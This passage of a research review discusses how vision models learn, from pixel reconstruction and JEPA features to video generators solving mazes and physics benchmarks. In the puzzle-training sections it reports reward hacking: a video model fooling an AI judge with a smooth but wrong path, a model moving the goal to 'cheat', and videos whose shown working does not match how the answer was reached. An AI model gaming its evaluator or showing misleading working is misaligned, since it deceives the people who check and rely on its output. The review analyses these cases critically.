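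Models that learn by producing pixels can take shortcuts too. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that an MAE can often fill a small gap plausibly by copying the patches around it. In its experiments, hiding blocks of 2 × 2 patches instead of single ones raised the ImageNet classification accuracy of the model's features by 19 points. Blocks of 8 × 8 gave poor results because the missing content was unpredictable. In video, a model can predict much of the next frame by copying the previous one.

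Geirhos also overstates how strongly the loss forces a generator to get everything right. A loss that averages over pixels weights errors by area. A ball 20 pixels across covers about 314 of the 921,600 pixels in a 720p frame, or 0.03%, so a model could draw the tennis court perfectly and leave out the ball with almost no increase in loss. Measuring the error in a compressed version of the clip changes the figure but not the problem. A generator trained only on cows in fields must also draw both cow and field, but its loss doesn't reward knowing that a cow could stand on a beach.

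Unusual images are a better test of generators. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) asked image generators to paint a named object white and everything else black, then measured the white area's overlap with the correct region on a scale from 0 to 100. They ran the same test on specialist models.

| Model | Manga | Paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (generator) | 55.9 | 81.8 |
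| GPT-Image-2 (generator) | 28.4 | 64.1 |
| Qwen-Edit-2511 (generator) | 13.0 | 49.4 |
| Flux.2-dev (generator) | 9.2 | 49.9 |
| Best specialist | 18.0 | 75.5 |

Google's generator easily beat the specialists, which fits Geirhos's argument. But two of the other generators did worse than the best specialist on both kinds of image, so training a model to generate isn't enough to make it robust. Specialists also remained more accurate on ordinary photographs. Di and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies can check whether the commercial generators had trained on similar tasks. A typical mistake by the generators was to redraw the scene instead of marking the object in place.

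Geirhos is probably right that a hard objective rules out some bad solutions. But an objective's difficulty depends on details such as the size of the hidden blocks and the level of noise, and a generative objective can be easy too.

### Combining the three objectives

Kataoka and colleagues base their hypothesis about general intelligence on three objectives: sequential prediction, open-ended generation and reconstruction. They expect that predicting what comes next in long videos would require a model to track objects, occlusion and camera movement. Open-ended generation, which explores what could exist, could let the model try out actions before taking them. Reconstruction, which infers what is hidden, would teach it about space and scale.

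Prediction, generation and reconstruction overlap. A model that predicts tokens in order is also a generator, since it can keep adding its own predictions to the sequence. Ramanan points out that reconstruction can also be a form of generation, because a model can generate a depth map to go with a photograph. One large generator might therefore cover all three, which would bring the hypothesis close to Geirhos's position.

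If a model learns different things from different objectives, training it on several should produce a better model than the same amount of training on one. The evidence is mixed. In VGGT, training on related geometric tasks together improved the results, and removing the camera term from the loss raised the error in its 3D points from 0.709 to 0.834.

Englert and Dubbelman combined objectives that differ more. They trained every model on the same collection of videos, with the same image encoder and 80,000 updates. DINOv2's objective did best overall. Adding the objective of VideoMAE, an MAE for video, improved image classification and segmentation (assigning each pixel to an object or category). But it made the model worse at tracking and at estimating camera position, even though video ought to help with both. The experiment was small, and the conflict might disappear in a larger model,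 but the result suggests that training on one objective can interfere with what a network learns from another. Neither experiment combined all three objectives that Kataoka and colleagues have in mind.

The second part of their hypothesis is that a model with a deep enough understanding of the world may already have many abilities, so the remaining problem is how to bring them out. They propose visual in-context learning, similar to what GPT-3 does with text. For example, a user might show a model three photographs, each followed by its depth map, and then a fourth photograph. The model would have to infer both the task and the format of the answer, with no change to its weights. They add that intelligence requires a world model, an internal model that predicts how a scene will change, including in response to actions, but that a system must also be able to use it for new goals.

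A group including Yutong Bai and Alexei Efros had built something like this in 2023. They trained their "large vision model" on 1.64 billion images and no text. They arranged the images in "visual sentences", such as consecutive frames of a video or a photograph followed by a map of its objects. Each image became 256 tokens, and a model with up to 3 billion parameters learned to predict the next token. Given a few example pairs of images and then a new image, it could often produce the matching output, and larger versions did better. But many of the tasks had appeared in its training sentences. For those, the examples probably helped the model identify a familiar task rather than learn a new one.

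In 2025, Jathushan Rajasegaran and colleagues trained next-token models on over a trillion visual tokens and found that performance scaled much as it does for language models, though at a different rate. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026), Gabeur, Long and colleagues say that early generative pretraining like Bai's scaled promisingly but was less effective than other methods. They built Google's Vision Banana by continuing to train Nano Banana Pro with a small share of ordinary vision tasks mixed in. Users instruct Vision Banana with words instead of visual examples. For example, a user can tell it to colour every skateboard pure yellow, and a simple program then picks out the yellow pixels.

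Vision Banana scored 69.9 at segmenting street scenes, compared with 65.2 for SAM 3, Meta's specialist segmentation model. A system trained on that benchmark scored 84.2. Vision Banana also narrowly beat the best specialist at estimating depth, by 0.929 to 0.918. It needed so little extra training that the original generator probably had most of the ability already, as the second part of the hypothesis predicts. But the training did change the model's weights, and both Vision Banana and Nano Banana Pro depend on text, so these results are only weak evidence for learning new tasks from visual examples.

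### Whether generators will replace feature learning

Ramanan bets that generative models will "take over" the learning of visual representations, making separate methods like DINO and JEPA unnecessary. He is impressed by how much Veo 3 and Nano Banana have learned from pixels, and he expects heavy investment to keep improving such models. LeCun and his colleagues disagree, arguing that a model that must reproduce every pixel wastes capacity because much of what a camera records is unpredictable or irrelevant.

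*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent results for LeCun's side. The researchers gave several frozen, pretrained video encoders of similar size the same small module for predicting the effects of actions. A planning program then used each encoder and its module to control a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer or close a door. With corrupted or partly blocked images, V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 83 of 180 attempts, while VideoMAEv2, which learned by restoring pixels, succeeded in one. On a task that none of the prediction modules had trained on, the V-JEPA models kept about nine tenths of their success rate, while VideoMAEv2 failed every time.

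V-JEPA also seems to represent the direction of time better than VideoMAE does. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could tell from frozen features whether a clip was running forwards or backwards. The classifier scored 80.8 with V-JEPA's features and 65.1 with VideoMAE's.

Predicting features is also faster than generating pixels. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a robot planning with a version of V-JEPA 2 needs about 16 seconds per action, while a comparable system that generates pixels needs about 4 minutes.

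These comparisons don't settle Ramanan's bet. Alrasheed and colleagues compared published models trained on different videos, although an older V-JEPA trained on about a tenth as much data as V-JEPA 2 performed almost as well. More importantly, VideoMAE fills in hidden patches and is very different from a modern video generator. *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) credits prediction over reconstruction and includes a diffusion model, but that model has at most 91 million parameters.

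Pixel reconstruction does much better in a comparison on still images. Yang and colleagues improved the MAE method, trained their model, Pixio, on 2 billion web images and compared it with DINOv3. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Pixio (pixels) | DINOv3 (features) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth in indoor photographs | 95.5 | 93.2 |
| Camera position from two indoor views | 80.5 | 68.5 |
| Segmentation of everyday scenes | 53.6 | 52.3 |
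| Segmentation of satellite images | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Robot control, average of four benchmarks | 78.4 | 75.3 |

Pixio did this with 631 million parameters, compared with DINOv3's 841 million. It was less accurate at classifying ImageNet images from frozen features, but DINOv3 had trained on ImageNet images and Pixio had not deliberately used any. Training a model to reconstruct pixels doesn't prevent it from learning useful features, and may preserve geometry particularly well.

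The most direct support for Ramanan's view comes from King and colleagues, who used Veo 3 as an encoder. They gave it a clip with some noise added, ran the network once and took the features from one of its inner layers. With Veo's weights unchanged, these features gave state-of-the-art results in recognising what people were doing with objects in short clips, and did well on depth and camera position. Earlier studies had found that video generators captured geometry but were poor at meaning, so this weakness seems to have shrunk as the generators improved. The features matched the meaning of captions best at a noise level of about 60%, where presumably much of the fine detail is lost but the overall scene remains.

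This is impressive, but Veo 3, unlike V-JEPA, learned with the help of text. In Englert and Dubbelman's comparison, which held the data and the number of updates equal, DINOv2's objective outperformed both diffusion and JEPA. This is only limited evidence against Ramanan's view, because diffusion models usually need much longer training than they had there.

The choice between pixels and features is also less stark than it appears in the argument. *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception* (2026) points out that Veo and similar generators also operate mostly on compressed clips. Veo's compressed version must contain enough to rebuild the video, but JEPA's features can leave out the leaves. Neither approach removes real uncertainty, such as what is behind a closed door.

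An engineer can check a video generator's prediction by watching it and would see, for example, if a cup had vanished. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) notes that V-JEPA produces no picture that an observer could use to check what it has learned. Some researchers now combine the two approaches. In *VR-JEPA* (2026), a JEPA predictor forecasts how a visual problem should unfold and guides a video generator that shows the solution.

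Ramanan's bet on generation looks reasonable for the very largest generators, but nobody has shown that generation uses a given training budget better than JEPA does. A fair test at the scale of Veo 3 would require training a JEPA model with comparable data and computing power.

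## How video generators perform on tasks they were not trained for

If learning to generate video teaches a model about the visual world, the model should be able to do visual tasks it was not trained for. Geirhos and his colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with Veo 3, using only prompts (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*). They gave it an image, which became the first frame, and a written instruction, and Veo 3 produced an eight-second video. To find the edges in a photograph, they asked for the edges to turn into black outlines while everything else faded away. To solve a maze, they asked for a red circle to slide along the white path to a green one.

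The study covers 18,384 videos. Of these, 744 came from 62 tasks that the researchers tried 12 times each and judged by eye. The other 17,640 came from seven tasks that they measured more carefully, usually with ten videos per image and with the older Veo 2 for comparison.

Veo 3's results on the 62 tasks were very uneven. It sharpened a blurred photograph in all 12 videos and solved a 4 × 4 Sudoku in eight. It succeeded only once each at popping numbered bubbles in the right order and convincingly colouring a black-and-white photograph. When asked to show a person getting a walnut out of an aquarium, it produced a suitable tool in 11 videos, but in all but one of those something passed through the glass. It also failed at other tasks, including tying two ropes together, completing a jigsaw and finding the word "CHEAT" in a grid of letters.

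Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success as a sign that the model has an ability, and frequent success as a sign that the ability is reliable. This is reasonable for studying what pretraining can teach, but one success in 12 attempts could be luck, especially when there are few possible answers.

These are the main results from the measured tasks, all with ten tries per image:

| Task | Veo 3 | For comparison |
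|---|---|---|
| Finding edges | 0.77 | 0.90 (best specialist) |
| Segmenting one to three large objects | 0.74 | 0.73 (Nano Banana, an image generator) |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture | 93% | 69% (guessing the number) |
| Solving 5 × 5 mazes | 78% | 14% (Veo 2) |

The edge score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed edges and false ones. Veo 3 lost points for outlining leaves and tyre treads that the human annotators had left out, so 0.77 probably understates how well it did. The segmentation score is the area where the predicted and correct shapes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Meta's specialist model SAM 2 did better than Veo 3 on this test, even though the researchers had picked easy photographs.

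The improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 is the most striking result. Google released the two models about half a year apart, and neither was designed to solve mazes. But the comparison can't show whether the improvement came from a bigger model, better data or something else, so the result is only loosely comparable to the scaling results for language models.

### Ten tries and 1,920 frames

Scores like these are called pass@10. Pass@*k* is the share of problems solved by at least one of *k* attempts. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, independently of the others, then

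pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Each picture in the animal test contained between one and nine animals, so a random guess at the number is right 11% of the time. Ten random guesses include the right number 69% of the time. Veo 3's 93% is clearly better than 69%, but less impressive than it looks on its own.

The same applies to mazes. In one of the 62 informal tasks, a mouse had to find its way to some cheese, and Veo 3 succeeded in two of 12 videos. At that rate, ten tries would include at least one success 84% of the time. For the 5 × 5 mazes, a pass@10 of 78% would require a success rate of only 14% per try if all the mazes were equally hard. Because some mazes are harder than others, the actual average rate per try must have been higher, but it could still have been far below 78%.

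Pass@*k* is useful when answers are easy to check, but much less so when nobody knows the answer. For example, a short program can check whether a circle has crossed a wall, so a user could generate ten videos and keep one that works. The researchers also tried taking the most common answer from ten attempts, which needs no answer key. They tested this on visual analogies, where the model sees how one object changes and has to change another in the same way. Veo 3 could usually copy a change of colour or size. On reflections and rotations it did worse than the one-in-three chance level, and the majority answer got worse with more attempts. It reflected and rotated the objects, but around the wrong axis.

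The score also depends on which frame is used. Each eight-second video has 192 frames, so ten videos have 1,920. The segmentation score of 0.74 comes from the best of these, which a user couldn't identify without already having the correct answer. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore also report results for the last frame. Those results can understate Veo's performance, because it tends to keep the scene moving after it has finished the task. They found that it helped to give Veo something harmless to animate at the end, such as a spinning colour wheel.

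The maze scores are more trustworthy on this point because the checking program tracked the circle through the whole video and rejected any attempt in which the circle jumped a wall or the goal moved.

### Prompt wording and the hidden rewriter

To measure the effect of wording, Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 grids with a pattern on the left half and asked it in ten ways to complete the mirror image. They used 25 recognisable shapes and 25 random patterns. With the best wording, Veo 3 got 48% of the shapes and 68% of the random patterns right in a single try. With the worst, it got 8% and 4%.

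The best prompt told Veo 3 to reflect the pattern instantly and leave the existing half unchanged. A prompt asking for a timelapse of a pixel artist at work scored 8%. In the segmentation test, asking for a green background instead of a white one raised the score from 0.66 to 0.74. The researchers suspect the reason is that so much video uses green screens. If they are right, Veo 3's training data included plenty of footage that resembled the correct output, even though the model was not trained for the task.

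Wiedemer and colleagues rightly call their scores a lower bound on what the model can do, since a better prompt might exist. But they chose their prompts carefully, so someone who typed the first wording that came to mind would probably get worse results.

A more serious problem is that a language model rewrites the user's instruction before Google's interface passes it to the video model. If the language model solves the puzzle and includes the solution in the new prompt, the video model only has to draw it. Wiedemer and colleagues think this probably happened with the Sudoku. They treated the rewriter and the generator as a single system, but they also gave images from the robot-navigation, maze and symmetry tasks to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that accepts images. It couldn't reliably solve the tasks on its own.

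This check makes it unlikely that the rewriter supplied whole solutions to those three tasks, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution. A language model that can't solve a maze might still turn a vague instruction into a clear one, and the symmetry test shows how much a clear instruction can improve performance. Gemini also did better than Veo 3 on small mazes when the researchers gave it the mazes as text, but it did worse on 9 × 9 mazes.

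Open-weight models provide better evidence because researchers can run them without a company's prompt rewriter. In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) studied how Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5 solve mazes and found that different starting noise led to very different routes. The prompt's wording can't explain those differences, so the generator must be doing at least some of the route-finding.

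The problem remains for commercial systems. *From Evaluation to Enhancement*, a September 2026 paper on reasoning in video models, tested five of them and lists only Wan2.5 and Wan2.6-Flash as letting users turn the rewriter off. It reports results for those two with the rewriter on and off. Reporting both would be good practice for other studies of zero-shot ability.

### Harder problems

A month after the Veo 3 study, *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Veo 3 on a broader and harder set of problems. Its benchmark, MME-CoF, covers 12 kinds of reasoning, including rotating shapes, counting objects, reading charts, clicking on the right button and locating features in medical images. Five experts picked the cases, mostly from existing tests for models that answer in text, and rewrote each question as an instruction for a video. The researchers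 generated six videos per case and rated the results good, moderate or bad.

Veo 3 did best on short problems with large, obvious objects. It could pick out a handbag in a busy scene, but not a tiny object, even when told where to look. It could follow a short path with few turns, but it failed almost every time on long routes with many branches. When asked to read a chart, it often zoomed in on roughly the right area, but it also changed the chart. In a cooking scene, it made a new cucumber appear instead of moving the existing one.

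Guo and colleagues conclude that video models are "not yet reliable" as standalone zero-shot reasoners, but might be useful alongside other reasoning systems. They compared Veo 3 with Sora 2, Kling and Seedance and found that most had limited ability in all categories.

The two groups agree on most of the facts. In the DeepMind study, Wiedemer and colleagues were looking for signs of ability, so they counted a task if the model succeeded once in 12 tries. Guo and colleagues wanted to know whether the answers were reliable. A model that solves a maze in two videos out of 12 could support both conclusions. The changed chart and the extra cucumber are still a problem for Geirhos's hopes, because a general vision tool must not alter what it is examining.

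### Whether the frames are steps in an argument

Language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, which is known as chain-of-thought. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that video models can similarly solve a problem step by step through the successive frames of a generated video, which they call chain-of-frames. Each frame changes the scene slightly, so a video of a circle moving through a maze looks like a record of someone working out the route.

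The generated video shows the circle's route to the goal, but probably not how the model worked out that route. A language model writes its words in order, whereas a standard video diffusion model removes noise from the whole clip together, and every frame can influence every other at each step. The frame in which the circle reaches the goal can therefore affect the frame in which it sets off.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, looked at what happens during this process. The model they studied uses flow matching, so at each step it predicts *v*, the difference between the noise and the clean clip. Subtracting a share *t* of this from the noisy clip *z*ₜ, where *t* is the noise level, gives an estimate of the finished clip at any stage:

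*ẑ*₀ = *z*ₜ − *t* · *v*

Turning this estimate back into images gives a rough preview of the final video. Early previews of a maze showed several routes at once, and the wrong ones faded as the model removed noise. In noughts and crosses, early previews showed several possible winning squares before the model settled on one. The researchers found overlapping possibilities of this kind in 72% of 200 examples. They argue that the reasoning happens across the denoising steps, and propose calling it "chain-of-steps".

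They also tried disrupting the process with noise. Replacing the entire clip at a single denoising step cut the model's score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing one frame at every step lowered it much less. This comparison is unfair, and much weaker evidence than the previews, because noise in all the frames destroys everything at once, whereas the model can restore a single bad frame from its intact neighbours.

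Newman and colleagues measured when the route becomes fixed, using mazes from Frozen Lake, a game in which an elf must reach a gift without falling into holes in the ice. On 4 × 4 mazes, Wan2.2's pattern of movement after five of its 40 denoising steps was already a 93% match for the finished video's. Wang and colleagues put the most sensitive stage later, around steps 20 to 30, but they studied a version of Wan2.2 with extra training on puzzles and a wider range of tasks. In both studies, the route was fixed well before the video was sharp.

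This makes it possible to improve the results without running the network more times. Instead of finishing ten videos, Newman and colleagues used the same number of network runs to start 73, ran each for five steps and then finished only the most promising one. On 6 × 6 mazes, a version that finished the best two raised the success rate from 44% to 55%. But the program that picked the promising drafts knew where the elf, the gift and the holes were, so the video generator did not solve the mazes entirely on its own.

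The length of the route affected success far more than the number of obstacles. Wan2.2 reliably solved mazes that needed up to nine moves, but almost never solved those that needed 13 or more, apparently because the video ended before the elf could reach the end. Using the last good frame of one video as the first frame of the next raised the success rate on mazes needing 10 to 13 moves from 7% to 67%, with no extra training but three times as much computation. On longer routes, errors built up and the rate reached only about 15%.

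When a route in Frozen Lake was too long for the clip, Wan2.2 often broke the game's rules. The gift jumped to a square beside the elf, or a second elf appeared next to the gift. Newman and colleagues call this cheating, though the model need not intend to deceive. The prompt describes an elf reaching a gift, and a video where the gift moves still fits that description. Ordinary video training doesn't penalise breaking the game's rules.

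But generating frames in order does seem to help. *ViDecide* (November 2026) describes video models that produce each new frame from the earlier ones and stop when the problem is solved. After training, these models beat fixed-length video generators on every benchmark in the paper. All the methods scored above 98% on one-step problems, so the advantage came from problems that needed more steps. Chain-of-frames may therefore be a good way to build future video models, even though it is a poor account of how Veo-style models work.

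### Training video models on puzzles

Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo 3 to a language model that has been pretrained but has not yet learned to follow instructions. If they are right, some extra training should bring out much more ability. Several groups have since tried this, and the important question is whether the training helps with problems it did not include.

The largest attempt is *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), by more than 50 researchers and engineers. They wrote programs that generate puzzles and videos of their solutions, and produced about a million training clips covering 100 kinds of task. They then trained Wan2.2 on up to 500,000 of these clips by adjusting a small set of added weights. The test includes new examples of 50 kinds of task from the training set, plus 50 kinds of task that the model had never trained on. They score each result from 0 to 1 using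 fixed rules.

| | Kinds of task in the training set | New kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.960 | 0.988 |
| Sora 2 | 0.569 | 0.523 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.531 | 0.429 |
| Wan2.2 before training | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| Wan2.2 after 200,000 clips | 0.767 | 0.611 |
| Wan2.2 after 500,000 clips | 0.760 | 0.610 |

The training transferred to new kinds of task, nearly doubling Wan2.2's score on them and putting it ahead of both commercial models, which had no such training. But the last 300,000 clips did not improve its scores, even on familiar tasks, and it still performed far worse than people. The researchers conclude that more data of the same kind won't close the gap.

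It is less clear what transferred. The scores give partial credit, so a model can score well without solving most of the puzzles. In one task, a dot has to collect a key and take it to a door of the same colour. Moving away from the start earns 30% of the marks and collecting the key another 35%, so a dot that never reaches the door can still score 0.65.

Much of the improvement may also come from learning to keep the rest of the scene unchanged. Before training, Wan2.2 often changed the layout or moved the keys and doors. Afterwards it was much better at changing only what the prompt mentioned, and its ordinary videos also contained less movement. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* puts this first, under the phrase "controllability before reasoning". All the tasks share a template and a plain visual style, so a model that has learned to avoid unwanted changes in 100 of them should do better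 in the other 50. This skill isn't the same as learning to reason, though the reasoning tests can't work without it.

A much smaller experiment suggests the same thing. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller, 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 on 30,000 examples of just three puzzles: mazes, FlowFree and Sokoban. In FlowFree, the player joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that don't cross and that fill the grid. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a bad push can be impossible to undo.

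Their model, trained on three puzzles, scored 60.2 out of 100 on the new kinds of task from the big suite, almost the same as the 61.0 of the larger Wan2.2 that had trained on 100 kinds. They report a gain of 34 points over a baseline, but that baseline is a different model, CogVideoX1.5. They give no score for their own model before training, so the size of the gain from training is unknown. Even so, if three puzzles prepare a model about as well as 100 kinds of task, the model is probably learning general habits, such as following instructions and keeping the scene stable, more than particular ways of reasoning.

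### Rewards for correct solutions

Zhu and colleagues trained their model in two stages. In the first it imitated videos of correct solutions. In the second it learned by reinforcement, which works as follows. For each puzzle, the model generates 16 videos, and a program checks each one against the rules and gives it a reward *R*. The training then compares each video with the rest of its group:

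*A* = (*R* − average *R* of the group) / (standard deviation of *R* in the group)

A positive *A* makes the denoising choices behind that video more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

This method learns nothing from a group of 16 videos that all get the same reward, as happens when only complete solutions count and every video fails. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this on FlowFree, where 1,000 training steps with an all-or-nothing reward raised the success rate only from 2.4% to 2.5%. They therefore gave partial credit, with 35% of the reward for leaving the original dots in place, 30% for keeping each colour connected, and the rest for valid paths and filling the grid. The all-or-nothing reward worked well on mazes, where the model already succeeded two times in three.

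These are the shares of puzzles completely solved:

| Model | Mazes | FlowFree | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Veo 3.1 | 26.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Wan2.2 (5B) before training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| After imitation | 66.1% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| After imitation and reinforcement | 72.2% | 7.9% | 6.1% |

Most of the improvement on mazes came from imitation. Reinforcement then roughly doubled or tripled the very low scores on the other two puzzles, but the final model still failed them more than nine times out of ten. That model was trained on 10,000 examples of each puzzle, while the general-purpose models were not, so the table is not a fair comparison.

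In their comparison with language models, Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 Pro solved 66% of the mazes and Gemini 3.1 Pro 23%, and suggest that working directly in images preserves spatial relationships that are lost in text. But their video model solved no mazes before training, and GPT-5.5 Pro did best among the models with no special training on puzzles, 40 points ahead of Veo 3.1. If anything, these results count against the idea that mazes naturally suit a visual medium.

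When Zhu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to only the first ten of the 20 denoising steps, the model did about as well on mazes as when they applied it to all 20 (72.2% compared with 72.3%), and it trained about 40% faster. This supports the work on early planning, since the later steps seem to contribute little to finding the route.

Puzzles suit this kind of training because a program can check the answer. Most of what people want from vision has no such program, and using another AI model as the judge can reward wrong answers. *Wan-R1* (2026) used Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, to judge whether each video had solved its maze. The video model learned to show a clearly visible figure moving smoothly along the wrong path, and the judge gave it high marks. Rewards based on the actual path worked much better. Zhu and colleagues had a milder version of the problem even with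 rule-based rewards. Their model could produce strange images that satisfied part of the checking program unless it was penalised for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

Good results from this kind of training have become fairly common. *OpenCoF* (2026) reports large gains on four benchmarks after training Wan2.2 on only 17,000 videos from 11 task families. The gains look weaker on problems with many steps. In *ViDecide*'s tests, the version of Wan2.2 trained on the big suite solved 11.3% of multi-step tasks, and a later model that also used reinforcement learning solved 7.7%. *ViDecide*'s frame-by-frame model reached 77.9% on FlowFree, while Zhu and colleagues got 7.9% on their version of the puzzle. The two puzzle sets may differ in difficulty, but a tenfold difference still suggests that the way a model generates video could matter more than the reward.

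### Checking the working as well as the answer

A video can end with the right answer and still show the wrong method. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* includes a task in which the model should try pieces one at a time in a gap, cross out those that don't fit and stop at the one that does. The trained Wan2.2 sometimes put the right piece in the gap after a sequence that only looked like trial and error. Such a video would mislead anyone who watched it to learn how the model reached its answer. The written reasoning of language models can mislead in the same way, but the problem is especially disappointing here because visible working is one of the attractions of solving problems through video.

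The tests of late 2026 address this and other weaknesses in different ways. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* tests models including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, and scores the last frame separately from the rest of the video. *VGI-Bench* (2026) replaces abstract puzzles with natural scenes in which the model must carry out a procedure to reach a goal. *VR-JEPA* compares recent commercial models such as Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0 and Veo 3.1 on a newer version of the big suite's test, again with half of its 100 tasks held out of training. Holding out whole kinds of task is the most important of these precautions, because as more developers train on mazes and Sudoku, success on those puzzles will be weaker evidence of what a model can do without such training.

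### Vision Banana and the meaning of "zero-shot"

Training has been more successful at bringing out ordinary visual skills. Veo 3's depth maps did little more than separate the foreground from the background, and it was inconsistent at colouring surfaces by the direction they faced. Vision Banana, Google's retrained version of the image generator Nano Banana Pro, does both tasks slightly better than the best specialist models it was compared with. Veo 3 and Vision Banana are different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. But the result fits the view of Gabeur and colleagues that the generator mainly had to learn the required format. A depth map can be used for measurement only if each colour stands for a definite distance, and a model can't learn a particular researcher's colour scheme from ordinary video.

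Gabeur and colleagues trained the model on web photographs labelled by Google's own models and on computer-generated scenes with known depths and surface directions. The model kept its original skills. In comparisons with Nano Banana Pro, human judges preferred the model's pictures 53.5% of the time when it generated them from text and 47.8% when it edited existing images.

In Vision Banana's results, "zero-shot transfer" means that none of the training data came from the benchmarks used for testing. The model had still been trained to segment images and estimate depth and surface direction, so only the pictures were new. In most of this debate, zero-shot means doing a task from an instruction alone, as Veo 3 had to. Specialist models trained on a benchmark's own data usually scored higher than Vision Banana. At separating individual objects, Vision Banana scored 47.5 with help from a small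 Gemini model, compared with 24.6 for the best specialist without such training and 54.1 for SAM 3, which had it.

Vision Banana is strong evidence that generators learn a lot about ordinary scenes. It is only weak evidence that they can take on new kinds of task, because Gabeur and colleagues tested it only on kinds they had trained it for. The model works on still images, so it also has little bearing on whether video adds anything.

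Other researchers have now repeated the method with models that anyone can download. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), released in November, reports competitive results on segmentation and geometry, although the quality of the generated pictures fell somewhat as perception improved. The model's internal features also became more useful for discovering objects and matching points between images. The main limitation was that the open generators started out worse at perception than Nano Banana Pro, and the extra training did not make up the difference. This suggests that most of the ability comes from the original pretraining.

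## Whether realistic video requires physical understanding

Vision Banana's depth maps show that an image generator can learn a good deal about where surfaces are. In their contribution to the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu focus on what a depth map leaves out, such as weight and friction. They argue that a convincing video of a falling cup is evidence that the model has learned what falling cups look like, but not that it represents mass, contact or friction.

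*Visual general intelligence* treats an image as a measurement. A camera records only the light that reaches it, and seeing means inferring the objects, materials and movements in the scene from that light. A system that has done this for a mug on a table can work out what the mug looks like from behind, or what happens if someone tilts the table. A system that has learned only how mugs on tables usually appear may get some of these right, but there is no particular reason to expect it to.

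### What there is to know about a door

Wu and Wu divide physical structure into five kinds. A door shows what each is good for.

| Kind of structure | In the case of a door | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | Door, frame, handle and hinges are separate parts | Which parts move together? |
| Intrinsic properties | Size, material, mass, the hinge axis and how far it turns | How far can the door open? |
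| Extrinsic conditions | The current angle, the lighting and the camera position | What would it look like from across the room? |
| Relations | The hinges join the door to the frame | What comes loose if someone removes the hinge pins? |
| Dynamics | How the door's motion changes when something pushes it | How long will it take to open? |

The last question draws on most of the others. Suppose the door is 0.8 metres wide, weighs 20 kilograms and turns without friction. Its resistance to turning, or moment of inertia, is

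*I* = ⅓ × 20 × 0.8² = 4.27 kg m²

A steady push of 10 newtons, always at right angles to the door and *r* metres from the hinge, gives an angular acceleration of 10*r*/*I*, where *I* is the door's moment of inertia about the hinge. A push at the handle, 0.72 metres from the hinge, opens the door by 60 degrees in 1.1 seconds. The same push at 0.12 metres takes 2.7 seconds. People rarely push a door that close to the hinge, so a model that had learned only how opening doors usually look might well show it opening at the usual speed.

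Wu and Wu allow physical properties to be represented in any format. A hinge's axis could be a number in a file or a pattern in a network's weights, so a video generator could in principle meet all their requirements. They leave open whether pixel prediction alone will produce one that does.

### Comparing generated videos with real experiments

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), including Geirhos as a senior author, tested this in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each from three angles. A model received either a clip of the first three seconds or only the final frame of that clip, and had to generate the next five seconds. A program then compared the generated video with the real one, measuring where, when and how much things moved, and how closely the pixels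 matched.

Two real takes of the same experiment never match exactly, so the Physics-IQ benchmark sets the score of a second real take at 100. Google's VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5, helped by having several frames as input. Runway Gen 3 scored 22.8, the best result for a model given only one frame, and the original Sora scored 10.0.

Sora's videos were the most realistic. When Gemini 1.5 Pro tried to identify the generated video in a pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and up to 86.9% of the time for other models. In one experiment, a burning match goes into a glass of water. In Runway's version, a candle appeared from nowhere and the match lit it, although every frame looked fine.

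The candle example is better evidence than the statistics. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy, but they tested only eight models, so a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.7 to count as significant. Sora also lost points for cutting to new shots and moving the camera, which are failures to follow instructions rather than physical errors.

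Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified*. They judged the prompts unclear for 69 of the 198 test videos and found movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. After they fixed these problems and changed the scoring, six newer models scored between 25.3 and 34.8, with xAI's Grok Imagine highest. Under the original rules, the best score for a model given a single frame had risen from Runway's 22.8 to Wan2.2's 35.4, a real but modest gain.

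Sora 2's changing scores make even that comparison uncertain. With the original prompts and scoring, it scored 42.8 in October 2025, 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. The October figure comes from a single run, but the drop is far larger than the usual variation between runs. Clearer prompts raised the April score to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. A company can change a hosted model without changing its name, so each score applies only to the date of the test.

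### Comparing two objects in the same video

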